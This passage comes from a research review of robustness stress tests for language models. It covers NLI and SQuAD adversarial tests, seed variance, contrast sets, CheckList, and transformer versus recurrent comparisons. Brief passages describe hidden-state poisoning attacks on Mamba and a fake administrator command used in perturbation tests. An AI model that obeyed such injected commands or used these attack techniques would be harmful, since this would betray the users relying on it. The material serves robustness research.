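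To test how much pre-training matters, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each of the five models on MultiNLI 20 times. The resulting 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched set. Their scores on the stress tests varied far more, and on many tests the scores also depended on which of the five pre-trained models had been fine-tuned. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy on matched MultiNLI and accuracy on each stress test, using only the matched half of tests that are split in two.

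| Stress test | Rank correlation with MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.40 |
| Length mismatch | 0.33 |
| Numbers | 0.18 |
| Negation | 0.17 |
| Word overlap | 0.08 |
| HANS | 0.07 |
| Antonyms | 0.05 |

Only the first two correlations are clearly above zero, and the one for length mismatch also disappears on the mismatched half. Choosing the most accurate of the 100 models would therefore help little or not at all in finding the most robust one. But these models differ by at most a point on MultiNLI, so we can't infer from these weak correlations what to expect from models 10 points apart.

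Scores on the stress tests were also only weakly correlated with each other. The correlation between negation and word overlap reached 0.5, which makes sense because both tests add a tautology to the hypothesis. The correlation between HANS and antonyms was about zero, so the copies that did worst on HANS didn't tend to be the ones that did worst on antonyms. This complicates the idea that a preference for overlapping sentences explains both failures, though that preference may still explain why scores are low on average.

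Models with similar benchmark results also behaved differently outside NLI. When models rated how similar two sentences were, their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. D'Amour and colleagues then measured how closely each model's associations between jobs and gender followed US employment statistics, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Comparing models on one run each

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes one trained model, not its architecture or training method. This matters for the 2020 comparison, because Aspillaga and colleagues give a single score per model and test, with no standard deviations.

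Zhou and colleagues trained large versions of the same three transformers ten times each, and their results make it possible to estimate the missing uncertainty. In the next table, the single 2020 score on matched pairs comes before the slash, and the mean and standard deviation of the ten runs come after it, all in percentages.

| Test | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length mismatch | 83.7 / 84.2 ± 0.2 | 87.2 / 87.3 ± 0.2 | 87.5 / 87.7 ± 0.2 |
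| Spelling errors | 79.5 / 79.3 ± 0.5 | 83.5 / 84.3 ± 0.3 | 85.3 / 85.7 ± 0.2 |
| Word overlap | 61.2 / 64.5 ± 1.7 | 71.0 / 67.5 ± 2.4 | 64.3 / 63.1 ± 1.7 |
| Negation | 57.3 / 62.3 ± 1.6 | 60.0 / 60.5 ± 3.3 | 59.0 / 60.0 ± 2.0 |
| Antonyms | 64.6 / 72.3 ± 1.0 | 74.7 / 84.3 ± 2.1 | 63.9 / 79.0 ± 1.9 |
| Numbers | 56.8 / 49.6 ± 4.2 | 63.9 / 62.1 ± 3.6 | 64.9 / 61.3 ± 5.3 |

The levels aren't strictly comparable. Zhou and colleagues also trained on SNLI, which probably explains much of the difference on antonyms. They say they used the mismatched halves of the tests, but they list the item counts of the matched halves. The standard deviations are still the best available guide to how misleading a single run can be.

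If two models have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, the gap between one run of each has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}$$

For BERT and XLNet on the negation test, this is 3.6 points. The 2020 study found XLNet ahead by 2.7 points, which could easily be chance, and over ten runs BERT was ahead. The ranking on numbers is also doubtful. XLNet's lead on antonyms is probably real, and so are the differences between BERT and the other two on length mismatch and spelling.

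Most of the large gaps between transformers and recurrent networks are also far too big to be caused by the random seed, but the small ones might be. For example, BERT led the gated-attention BiLSTM by 2.9 points on matched word overlap. If the BiLSTM varies about as much as ESIM, another recurrent model in the ten-run study, that gap has a standard deviation of a little over 2 points.

Question answering scores varied less. When distracting sentences were added, the F1 scores of the smaller versions of BERT and XLNet had standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.2 points. The differences of about 3 points between transformers ranked next to each other on AddOneSent are therefore probably real, though the large versions may vary more.

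### Contrast sets

Repeated runs show how much a score varies, but not what a model gets wrong. Gardner and colleagues propose that a dataset's creators edit some of its test items slightly by hand, usually so that the correct answer changes. For example, "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" means that she was picked first, and replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

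A model is consistent on a contrast set $C(x)$ around an item $x$ if it gets every member right:

$$f(x') = y' \quad \text{for all } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

The edits are small so that they change the answer but leave most surface cues in place. In the invented benchmark, a model that follows only the cue would get one item right in each pair of an original and its edited version, so its accuracy would be 50% but its consistency would be zero. Real models can also have a large gap between the two, as Qwen3-8B did on negated MultiNLI pairs.

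Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including reading comprehension and film reviews. Models scored lower on these sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, one person could write about 1,000 items in roughly a week. Gardner and colleagues didn't use a model to select the edits, to avoid tailoring the sets to one model's weaknesses, as AddSent does. A contrast set covers only a few of the possible edits, so even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that a model has the skill being tested.

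### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrow a method from software testing. Their tool, CheckList, has a grid with one row for each capability, such as negation, handling names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- Minimum functionality tests are simple items with known answers, much like the competence tests for NLI.
- Invariance tests make a change that should leave the answer alone, as the distraction and noise tests do.
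- Directional tests make a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

The result is a failure rate for each cell instead of one average. The next table shows the failure rates, in percent, on a task where a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The smaller version of BERT has an accuracy of 91.1% on this task, and the smaller version of RoBERTa has 91.3%.

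| The model should recognise that | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| life "before becoming" an agent is not life "after becoming" one | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| eating before 10pm is not eating after 10pm | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| being an advisor is not having been one | 61.8 | 96.8 |
| becoming more optimistic is becoming less pessimistic | 69.4 | 100.0 |

The two models differ by 0.2 points in accuracy but have opposite results on the first row. The failure rates call for some caution, though, because each test fills in a template, and retraining could change a rate a great deal, as it does on the numerical test for NLI. Every example within each of these four tests also has the same correct answer, so a model could pass the first three by always answering "not duplicates".

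A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model found new bugs with CheckList, although they had already tested the model extensively. In a separate study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

### Rewording the benchmark

The exact wording of a benchmark question may itself be a cue for language models trained on web text. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested this on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions about school science. One model reworded each question without changing the answer options, and a model from a different family answered both versions.

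Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 84% on the easier questions and from 89% to 83% on the harder ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 84% to 74% and from 75% to 69%. Both models are small, with about 7 billion parameters, and Navarro Carranza ran them in compressed form, so the results may not apply to larger systems.

The drops may also be partly due to faulty paraphrases. Each set had about 300 questions, so 6 points correspond to about 18 questions. The automatic checks tested only whether each paraphrase was long enough and differed from the original question. Navarro Carranza found by hand some paraphrases that added or removed information. He didn't check whether the models had seen ARC during training, so the results can't distinguish memorisation of the questions from a more general sensitivity to wording.

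### Grading the severity

Most of the stress tests so far apply one fixed amount of damage. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, published in August, grades the damage instead. The study starts from 100 school mathematics problems and alters them in seven ways, at five levels each, which gives 4,473 tests. Two measures supplement accuracy. Stability gives more weight to heavily altered items:

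$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the answer to item $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $m_i$ measures how much of the text changed. The collapse point is the lowest level $k$ at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on unaltered problems:

$$\min\{k : \text{Acc}_k < 0.8 \times \text{Acc}_0\}$$

The table shows accuracy on the unaltered problems and stability on four kinds of alteration, in percent.

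| Model | Unaltered | Typos and noise | Irrelevant sentences | Padding | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 85.3 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 72.3 | 47.2 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 56.1 |

GPT-4o mini was 17 points more accurate than Phi-4 Mini on unaltered problems but did worse when irrelevant sentences or padding surrounded them. It collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences, while the other three models never collapsed on that test. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild wrong suggestion to a fake command from an administrator.

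One of the seven alterations makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to say so. The models did this for 92% to 95% of problems with missing information. When the premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did so in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise tended to calculate an answer. A benchmark that contains only answerable problems does not test for this failure, so even a perfect score would not rule it out.

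The five levels of this last alteration are different kinds of unanswerable question, not degrees of severity, so a collapse point means little. Language models generated the tests and did much of the checking, and no humans validated the tests. The checks rejected about a fifth of the candidates, so some problems count more than others. This may be why Phi-4 Mini seems to improve with padding. Stronger models than these four were available by August 2026, and the study covers only school mathematics.

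## Why do the transformers do better than the recurrent networks?

The 2020 comparison can't show why the transformers do better, because BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa differ from the recurrent baselines in at least four ways besides architecture, and any of these could help explain their higher stress test scores. Other studies suggest that pre-training matters a good deal. Nobody appears to have tested whether self-attention itself makes a model more robust on these stress tests, although suitable pairs of models have existed since 2023.

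### Four differences besides architecture

| | Transformers | Recurrent baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | the whole network, on billions of words | at most the word vectors |
| Size | 24 layers | a few layers |
| Vocabulary | pieces of words | mostly whole words |
| Premise and hypothesis | one joint sequence | two separate vectors |

Aspillaga and colleagues suggest early in the paper that the number of parameters and the pre-training could explain the transformers' advantage. For the spelling test, they credit self-attention instead. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

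The last row of the table applies only to NLI. The BiLSTMs there encode each sentence separately, so they can't compare the two sentences word by word. On an antonym pair, they have to detect one changed word from two vectors that each summarise a whole sentence. In question answering, Match-LSTM and BiDAF do match the question against the passage. Match-LSTM still lost about half of its exact match score when a random distracting sentence was added, while the transformers lost about a fifth, so joint reading can't explain that gap.

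Three further models would help separate the causes. An LSTM with attention across the two sentences would show how much reading them together contributes. An LSTM with BERT's pre-training would show the effect of pre-training without self-attention, and a transformer trained only on MultiNLI would show the effect of self-attention without pre-training.

Partial versions of these controls exist. ESIM, a recurrent model with attention between the sentences, still failed on HANS, so reading the sentences together was evidently not enough there, though BERT did only slightly better. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) summarises earlier work that found self-attentive models more robust than LSTMs to small adversarial changes. That work covered a translation transformer as well as BERT. Translation systems of that period usually had no separate pre-training,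 so the result is some evidence that architecture contributes to the transformers' advantage.

### Changing the training and keeping the architecture

Training can change a model's robustness a lot even when the architecture stays the same. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) pre-trained the smaller version of BERT with adversarial training, which exposes the model to small, deliberately harmful changes in its input. The new model's F1 score was 6.4 points higher than the ordinary model's on AddSent and 5.0 points higher on AddOneSent.

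Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared eight pre-trained encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They deleted each word of a text with probability $\varepsilon$ and measured how well the model's similarity scores for sentence pairs still agreed with human ratings. If $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is that agreement, they fitted the curve

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1 - A)$$

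where $k$ sets how fast the score falls and $A$ is the share of the score that can be lost. The eight encoders began with values of $k$ between 2.1 and 9.7. After the same short training on 50,000 entailment pairs from SNLI, all eight had values between 1.41 and 1.57. With $k$ at 1.5 and $A$ close to 1, a model keeps about 86% of its score when a tenth of the words are missing.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, determines how a model responds to missing words. The second set of values supports this conclusion. The first set is weaker evidence because the encoders had not yet learned to produce vectors for comparing sentences. All eight encoders are also transformers, and giving an LSTM the same training would show whether it ends up on the same curve. When letters were corrupted, the models' results still differed considerably after the shared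 training, mainly because of their different tokenisers.

### Natural changes in the data

The broadest comparison with LSTMs comes from Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained models on text from one source and tested them on unaltered text from another, such as short film reviews by critics (SST-2) and long ones by ordinary viewers (IMDb). Their seven datasets cover sentiment, sentence similarity, reading comprehension and NLI.

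The paper reports how far a model's score falls when the test text comes from a different source than the training text. An LSTM trained to rate the similarity of image captions fell from a correlation of 79.8 with human ratings to 43.1 on video captions, while RoBERTa went from 94.2 to 94.3. The paper gives the LSTM's loss as "over 35%", but that is the drop in points, and the relative drop is 46%.

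This measure has a weakness, because the second test set may be easier or harder than the first. From SST-2 to IMDb, the LSTM and the large BERT both lost 5.3 points, which looks like a tie. Comparing two versions of each model on the same test set avoids the problem. In the next table, the score before the slash is for the version trained on the same source as the test set, and the score after it is for the version trained on the other source. The first two rows show accuracy in percent, and the rest show correlations multiplied by 100.

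| Test set | Other training source | LSTM with GloVe vectors | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | SST-2 | 91.3 / 82.1 | 92.9 / 88.3 | 94.3 / 92.8 |
| SST-2 reviews | IMDb | 87.4 / 79.9 | 93.6 / 88.6 | 95.6 / 91.0 |
| Video captions | image captions | 85.6 / 43.1 | 93.9 / 90.5 | 94.9 / 94.3 |
| Image captions | video captions | 79.8 / 49.0 | 92.8 / 86.8 | 94.2 / 90.4 |
| Headlines | news sentences | 69.9 / 15.6 | 88.3 / 71.7 | 91.3 / 83.9 |
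| News sentences | headlines | 46.7 / 25.4 | 81.6 / 63.6 | 86.8 / 75.5 |

Training on the wrong kind of review lowers the LSTM's score on IMDb by 9.2 points and BERT's by 4.6, so the two models are no longer tied. The transformers' scores drop less in every row of the table.

The gap between BERT and the LSTM is by far the largest on sentence similarity. On that task, the LSTM encodes each sentence separately and compares the two vectors, while BERT reads both sentences together, which again confounds the comparison. The gap is much smaller on film reviews, where joint reading can't matter because each input is a single text.

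When the change of source is mild, the transformers have no clear advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained models on reviews of one kind of restaurant (American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese) and tested them on the other three. On average over the twelve combinations, an LSTM with word2vec vectors lost 0.8 points, BERT 0.8 and RoBERTa 0.9. In reading comprehension, an older system called DocQA lost 1 to 2 points when its training questions came from a different news organisation than its test questions, about the same as BERT.

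For NLI, Hendrycks and colleagues tested only transformers, whose scores hardly fell when the genre changed. Recurrent networks' scores don't seem to fall either, since both BiLSTMs in the 2020 study scored 0.6 points higher on MultiNLI's unfamiliar genres than on the familiar ones.

### Size, data and confidence

Size alone didn't help in these experiments. The large BERT lost as much as the smaller one between IMDb and SST-2 (4.3 points each), and more between headlines and news sentences (24.7 points compared with 17.1). This doesn't rule out an effect over a wider range of sizes. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that larger language models generally scored higher on text with typos, but that these models also lost accuracy as the number of typos increased.

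More varied pre-training data seemed to help, since RoBERTa usually lost less than BERT, but the two models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe's word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion, so the amount of text can't fully explain the transformers' advantage. A likely reason for it is that GloVe supplies one fixed vector per word, and the LSTM on top of it has to learn everything else from the task's own examples.

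The transformers were also better at recognising unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and colleagues gave film review classifiers unrelated material, such as newsgroup posts, and treated low confidence as a sign that a text was unrelated. They set the confidence threshold to flag 95% of the unrelated texts, then measured the share of real film reviews flagged by mistake. That share averaged 85% for the LSTM with GloVe vectors, 43% for RoBERTa and 31% for BERT. Random flagging would give 95%. RoBERTa's extra data evidently didn't improve it on this measure.

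### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, using ten of the same types of model. They reversed 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training labels on SST-2 and IMDb and did not change the test items. With 30% reversed, the LSTMs' accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.9%, and the transformers' accuracy fell from 94.3% to 80.4%.

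These figures use the best model in each group at each level, but two tables in an appendix list different accuracies for RoBERTa and the large BERT. At the 30% level, one table lists 69.8% for RoBERTa and 72.5% for the large BERT. The other, which lists maximum accuracies, has 88.7% and 88.0%, higher than either LSTM (82.9% and 81.7%). The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the tables may refer to different datasets. According to the second table, the two large transformers keep 86% to 87% of their above-chance accuracy and the LSTMs keep 88% to 91%, so the LSTMs' advantage mostly disappears.

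The summary measure also favours models that change little, however bad they are. For each step between two levels, it divides the change in the percentage of reversed labels, $\Delta P$, by the change in accuracy, $\Delta A$:

$$R = \frac{|\Delta P|}{|\Delta A|}$$

It then averages the steps, which gives 245 for the LSTMs and 110 for the transformers. A model that always predicted "positive" regardless of its training would have a $\Delta A$ of zero and therefore an infinite score.

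The title's claim is still reasonable, because the smaller BERT lost 11 points in both tables, more than either LSTM. But Mishra and colleagues tested how well models learn from bad labels, not how well they handle altered test items. A large network can fit wrong labels closely, which could hurt it in their study without making it any worse at ignoring "and true is true". The study is therefore not evidence against the stress test results or those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

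### Does higher accuracy bring robustness?

The transformers may be more robust simply because they are better at the task. Aspillaga and colleagues lean towards this view because RoBERTa, XLNet, BERT and Match-LSTM rank in that order both on ordinary SQuAD and under AddOneSent. They call this hopeful because it suggests that the models are getting better at reading, not just memorising more.

The ranking is only modest evidence, because four models would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24. The stacked BiLSTM is a clear counterexample in the NLI results. It was 4 points more accurate than the plain BiLSTM on unaltered matched pairs but lost a larger share of its accuracy on every distraction and noise test. With one misspelled word, its accuracy fell by 31.1%, compared with 7.4% for the plain BiLSTM.

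Hendrycks and colleagues call greater accuracy a flawed explanation. In their tests, the LSTM with GloVe vectors scored 91.3% on IMDb and the smaller BERT 91.8%, but on SST-2 the same two models scored 79.9% and 87.6%. The transformer must have had some advantage that its accuracy on IMDb didn't show.

In a newer study, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) take the other side and argue that robustness appears by itself once a model has mastered a task. They gave nine open models 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. Each item came in 24 variants that combined a paraphrased prompt, two or four worked examples, meaningless characters and two settings for the randomness of the output. They counted an item as robust only if the model gave the same answer all 24 times.

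Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure. Some link is inevitable, because a model that is always right is always consistent. To allow for this, they computed how often a model with accuracy $p$ would be right on all 24 variants if its errors were independent:

$$p^{24}$$

For an accuracy of 97%, this gives a baseline of 48%. On the film reviews, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of items. The baseline is fairly easy to beat, though, since any model that always fails on the same few hard items will do so.

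Most of the 92.4% probably reflects differences between datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on the science questions to 97% on the film reviews, so the result mainly shows that models answer easy questions more consistently than hard ones. It is much less informative about how two models compare on the same task. On BoolQ, for example, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller one on 56%.

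Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reanalysed a benchmark of questions about tables, and found a correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and robustness across its datasets. But on one of these datasets, FinQA, the most robust of the 14 models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 63% for robustness and 4% for accuracy. A model can be this inaccurate and still score well because the benchmark measures robustness by how much the score on an item varies, and scores vary little when a model nearly always fails.

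They suggest that researchers could pay less attention to measuring robustness, since it should improve along with accuracy. That goes too far for the kinds of test examined here, because their changes were mild, none was designed to mislead a model, and they list adversarial attacks among the cases their conclusions may not cover. The evidence as a whole fits a weaker rule, that a large gap in accuracy usually comes with a gap in robustness, as between RoBERTa and Match-LSTM on SQuAD. A small gap in accuracy predicts very little about robustness, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they compared 100 BERT models with nearly equal MultiNLI scores.

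### Recurrent networks with modern pre-training

Recurrent language models have returned since 2020, now with pre-training on the scale of a transformer's. RWKV and xLSTM are updated recurrent designs. Mamba belongs to a related family called state-space models. It reads one token at a time and updates a state $h_t$ from the previous state and the current input $x_t$:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t$$

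The matrices $\bar{A}_t$ and $\bar{B}_t$ depend on the current token and control how much of the old state is kept, similar to an LSTM's gates.

These models are useful controls because some have close transformer counterparts. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) compared Mamba and RWKV with the Pythia transformers, all trained on the same English text collection, the Pile. It measured how well the models predict human reading behaviour, not robustness. On ordinary benchmarks, *Mamba* (2023) reports averages of 63.3% for Mamba-2.8B and 59.1% for the Pythia model of the same size. So recurrence itself is probably not why the 2020 baselines were so much less accurate.

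No published results appear to compare any of these models with transformers of equal size on the NLI or SQuAD stress tests. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) make the closest comparison in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*. They asked true-or-false questions about scientific abstracts and inserted a short phrase after the relevant text, intended to make the model lose what it had read. A recurrent model can't look back at earlier words, so it loses any information that is overwritten in its state, whereas a transformer can still attend to the original text.

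Mamba-2.8b answered about 62% of the questions correctly without a plain-language phrase and 55% on average with one. Pythia-2.8b stayed at about 52%, but that is close to guessing, so its accuracy could hardly fall. SmolLM3, a stronger transformer, was nearly perfect with or without a phrase, but it was trained very differently. Jamba, a much larger hybrid in which seven of every eight blocks are Mamba blocks, was also nearly perfect with or without the same phrases in tests by Le Mercier and colleagues. Its accuracy collapsed only with phrases optimised using access to a model's internals. These results show a weakness specific to Mamba's design, but they don't measure how an ordinary distracting sentence would affect Mamba.

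Other studies suggest that the order of the text matters more for recurrent models. In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025), information at the end of a prompt had the most influence on Mamba. *RWKV* (2023) reports that reordering prompts written for GPT models raised RWKV's F1 score from 44.2% to 74.8%. AddSent puts its distracting sentence at the end of the passage, so it might especially affect models that read only from left to right. Match-LSTM and BiDAF read in both directions, so this wouldn't explain their losses.

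For misspellings, the tokeniser may matter more than recurrence. *MambaByte* (2024) compared two Mamba models trained with the same amount of computation, and noise degraded the performance of the one that used subword tokens much more than that of the one that read single bytes. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) calls Mamba robust to small input perturbations, but its experiments concern rounding errors and fine-tuning methods, not altered text.

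A fair comparison of Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b would be relatively simple to run. The models have the same size, training data and tokeniser, and both would read the premise and hypothesis as one sequence. Researchers could fine-tune each model several times on MultiNLI and SQuAD, then apply the original stress tests. If both models' scores fell by about the same amount, pre-training would be the better explanation for the transformers' advantage in 2020. If distracting sentences lowered Mamba's scores much more than Pythia's, Mamba's inability to look back would be the likely cause.

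## Does a failed stress test show a flaw in the model, the training data or the test?

A failed stress test can result from a flaw in the model, the training data or the test, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Retraining the model on some stress items gives better evidence. After retraining on only 100 items with added tautologies, the recurrent model ESIM almost stopped failing on them, which points to a gap in its training data, MultiNLI. Retraining on up to 1,000 misspelled items barely helped it with misspellings. The improvement often doesn't extend far beyond the items used for retraining. A BiLSTM retrained on items containing the tautology "false is not true" scored 68.9% on test items with that clause, but 49.0% on items with "green is not red".

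### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, compare their method to a vaccine. They give a model a small dose of the test it fails and see whether it adapts:

1. Train the model on the original dataset. Measure its score $o$ on the original test set and its score $s$ on the stress test.
2. Set aside some stress items and continue training on them. Liu and colleagues used up to 1,000 items and stopped once the score on the original development set had not improved for five passes.
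3. Measure both scores again, using stress items the model has not trained on.

If $s'$ is the new stress score, the share of the gap that the model has closed is

$$G = \frac{s' - s}{o - s}$$

Liu and colleagues interpret the result as follows:

- If the gap closes and the original score holds, the training data probably lacked variety, since the model learned the new items easily.
- If neither score changes, the model has a weakness that exposure to such items doesn't fix.
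- If the original score falls, the stress items conflict with the original data. Their labels may have different frequencies, or one of the two sets may contain surface cues that the other lacks.

They tested ESIM and the decomposable attention model on five of the NLI stress tests. They tested BiDAF and QANet, which combines convolution and self-attention, on SQuAD with distracting sentences. None of the four models was pre-trained the way BERT was.

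| Stress test | Gap after fine-tuning | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, negation | over 90% closed by ESIM with 100 items | holds |
| Spelling errors, length mismatch | mostly remains | holds |
| Numbers | closed by ESIM with 100 items, by decomposable attention with 750 | falls substantially |
| Distracting sentences | over 60% closed by BiDAF with 400 items | falls by 7% for BiDAF |

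The first row is good evidence of a gap in MultiNLI, because 100 items are less than 0.03% of its training set. But every word overlap item ends in the same four words, so a model can learn to handle these items by ignoring that phrase, without learning that adding a tautology doesn't change the correct label.

The second row is harder to interpret. Misspellings vary from item to item, so 1,000 examples may be too few to learn from. The lack of vectors for misspelled words can't be the whole problem, because ESIM adapted no better when Liu and colleagues added a component that reads letters. On length mismatch, ESIM started only 2.5% below its original score, which is a real gap but a small one to call a fundamental weakness.

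For the numerical test, the flaw is at least partly in the test itself. ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 pairs. It more likely learned to label pairs by the position of "more than" and "less than", a method that labels over 80% of them correctly but would give wrong answers on MultiNLI.

The antonym test was left out of fine-tuning because all its pairs are contradictions. Fine-tuning on it would only teach a model to answer "contradiction" every time.

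The repairs may also look slightly better than they are, because Liu and colleagues report the learning rate that gave the best stress score for each number of items. This favours settings that happened to suit the test.

### A repair that covers one tautology

Naik and colleagues had already tried retraining a year earlier, with far more data. They doubled the MultiNLI training set by adding a copy of every pair with "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis, then retrained two models on it. The table shows accuracy on matched pairs, in percent.

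| Model | Unaltered | "false is not true" | "green is not red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BiLSTM, before | 70.2 | 51.4 | – |
| Plain BiLSTM, after | 70.2 | 68.9 | 49.0 |
| Stacked BiLSTM, before | 74.2 | 39.5 | – |
| Stacked BiLSTM, after | 66.6 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

Retraining closed 93% of the gap for the plain BiLSTM without lowering its ordinary accuracy. On the unfamiliar tautology, "green is not red", the model did no better than it had on the familiar one before retraining. Naik and colleagues give no earlier score for the unfamiliar tautology, but unless it is much harder than the familiar one, retraining hardly helped the model with it.

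The stacked BiLSTM's accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by 7.6 points, but its score on the negation test rose by 9.8 points. This contradicts the paper's statement that the model got worse on all the tests.

These results complicate the inoculation method. On the same negation test, ESIM and the plain BiLSTM recovered without losing ordinary accuracy, while the stacked BiLSTM recovered only partly and lost some ordinary accuracy. The models and training procedures differed, so the outcome doesn't depend on the test alone. Failure on the same test may therefore come from a gap in the training data for one model and from a weakness in the model itself for another.

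Naik and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't need practice on specific distracting clauses, because people ignore them naturally. That seems right, so a repair is better tested with a new tautology than with new items that contain the old one.

### Moving the distracting sentence

Jia and Liang found the same problem in question answering. They trained BiDAF from scratch on SQuAD plus distracting sentences from AddSent. They used the program's raw output because having crowdworkers correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much. The model's F1 score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary SQuAD fell only from 75.8 to 75.1.

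Jia and Liang then modified the test by moving the distracting sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and using new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, against 34.3 for a model without the extra training. It had closed 87% of the gap on the original test but only 12% on the modified one. They suggest that the model had simply learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

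More varied training data solved much of this problem. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) put the distracting sentence at a random place in the passage. They drew each fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the same type, so that the model could not identify the sentence by particular names. Their model was a stronger version of BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, pre-trained word vectors that depend on context. Altered passages made up a fifth of its training data. The table gives F1 scores.

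| Training data | SQuAD | Sentence last | Sentence first | Random place | First, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied sentences | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Changing the position of the sentence containing the fake answer lowered scores far more than changing the fake answers. A model trained with the sentence always at the end scored 28 points lower when the sentence came first. When the fake answers changed, a model trained with random positions but a fixed set of fake answers scored only 3 points lower than the model trained with both varied.

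Wang and Bansal also used WordNet to mark each word that had a synonym or antonym in the other text. They write that these features improve robustness only in combination with the adversarial training, but their table shows a gain of about 2 points on AddSent with or without it. The combination helped more clearly on ordinary SQuAD, where the score recovered from 83.5 to 84.5.

On AddSent, 64% of this final model's remaining errors were on questions it had already got wrong without the distracting sentence. Only a third of the wrong answers came from the distracting sentence, and some of those sentences were malformed and actually answered the question.

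This is a much broader fix than Jia and Liang's, but all the test sentences came from variants of one program. The model may have learned some other sign of an added sentence, such as a fake answer that doesn't fit the topic of the article. Wang and Bansal didn't test the model on distracting sentences made another way, such as AddAny's gibberish.

Another kind of adversarial training alters the model's word vectors instead of the text. At each step, it shifts them by a small amount in the direction that most increases the model's error:

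$$r = \epsilon \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the word vectors, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the shift. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) used a version of this method to raise BERT's F1 score from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent and from 71.1 to 72.5 on AddOneSent. They attribute most of the gain to generally better reading, since the score on ordinary SQuAD also rose by a point. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a larger gain, about 5 points, for the smaller version of RoBERTa.

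Even 5 points is small compared with the 34 that Wang and Bansal gained on AddSent. This is probably because training on slightly shifted word vectors reduces oversensitivity, whereas AddSent's distracting sentences exploit overstability.

### Withholding parts of HANS

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's training set, about 8% of its size, and retrained all four of their models. BERT and ESIM then scored almost 100% on every part of HANS, and their MultiNLI accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

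The decomposable attention model got only 26% of the non-entailed word-overlap pairs right, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. This is the clearest case of a flaw in the model, because it has no information about word order and no amount of training data can make up for that.

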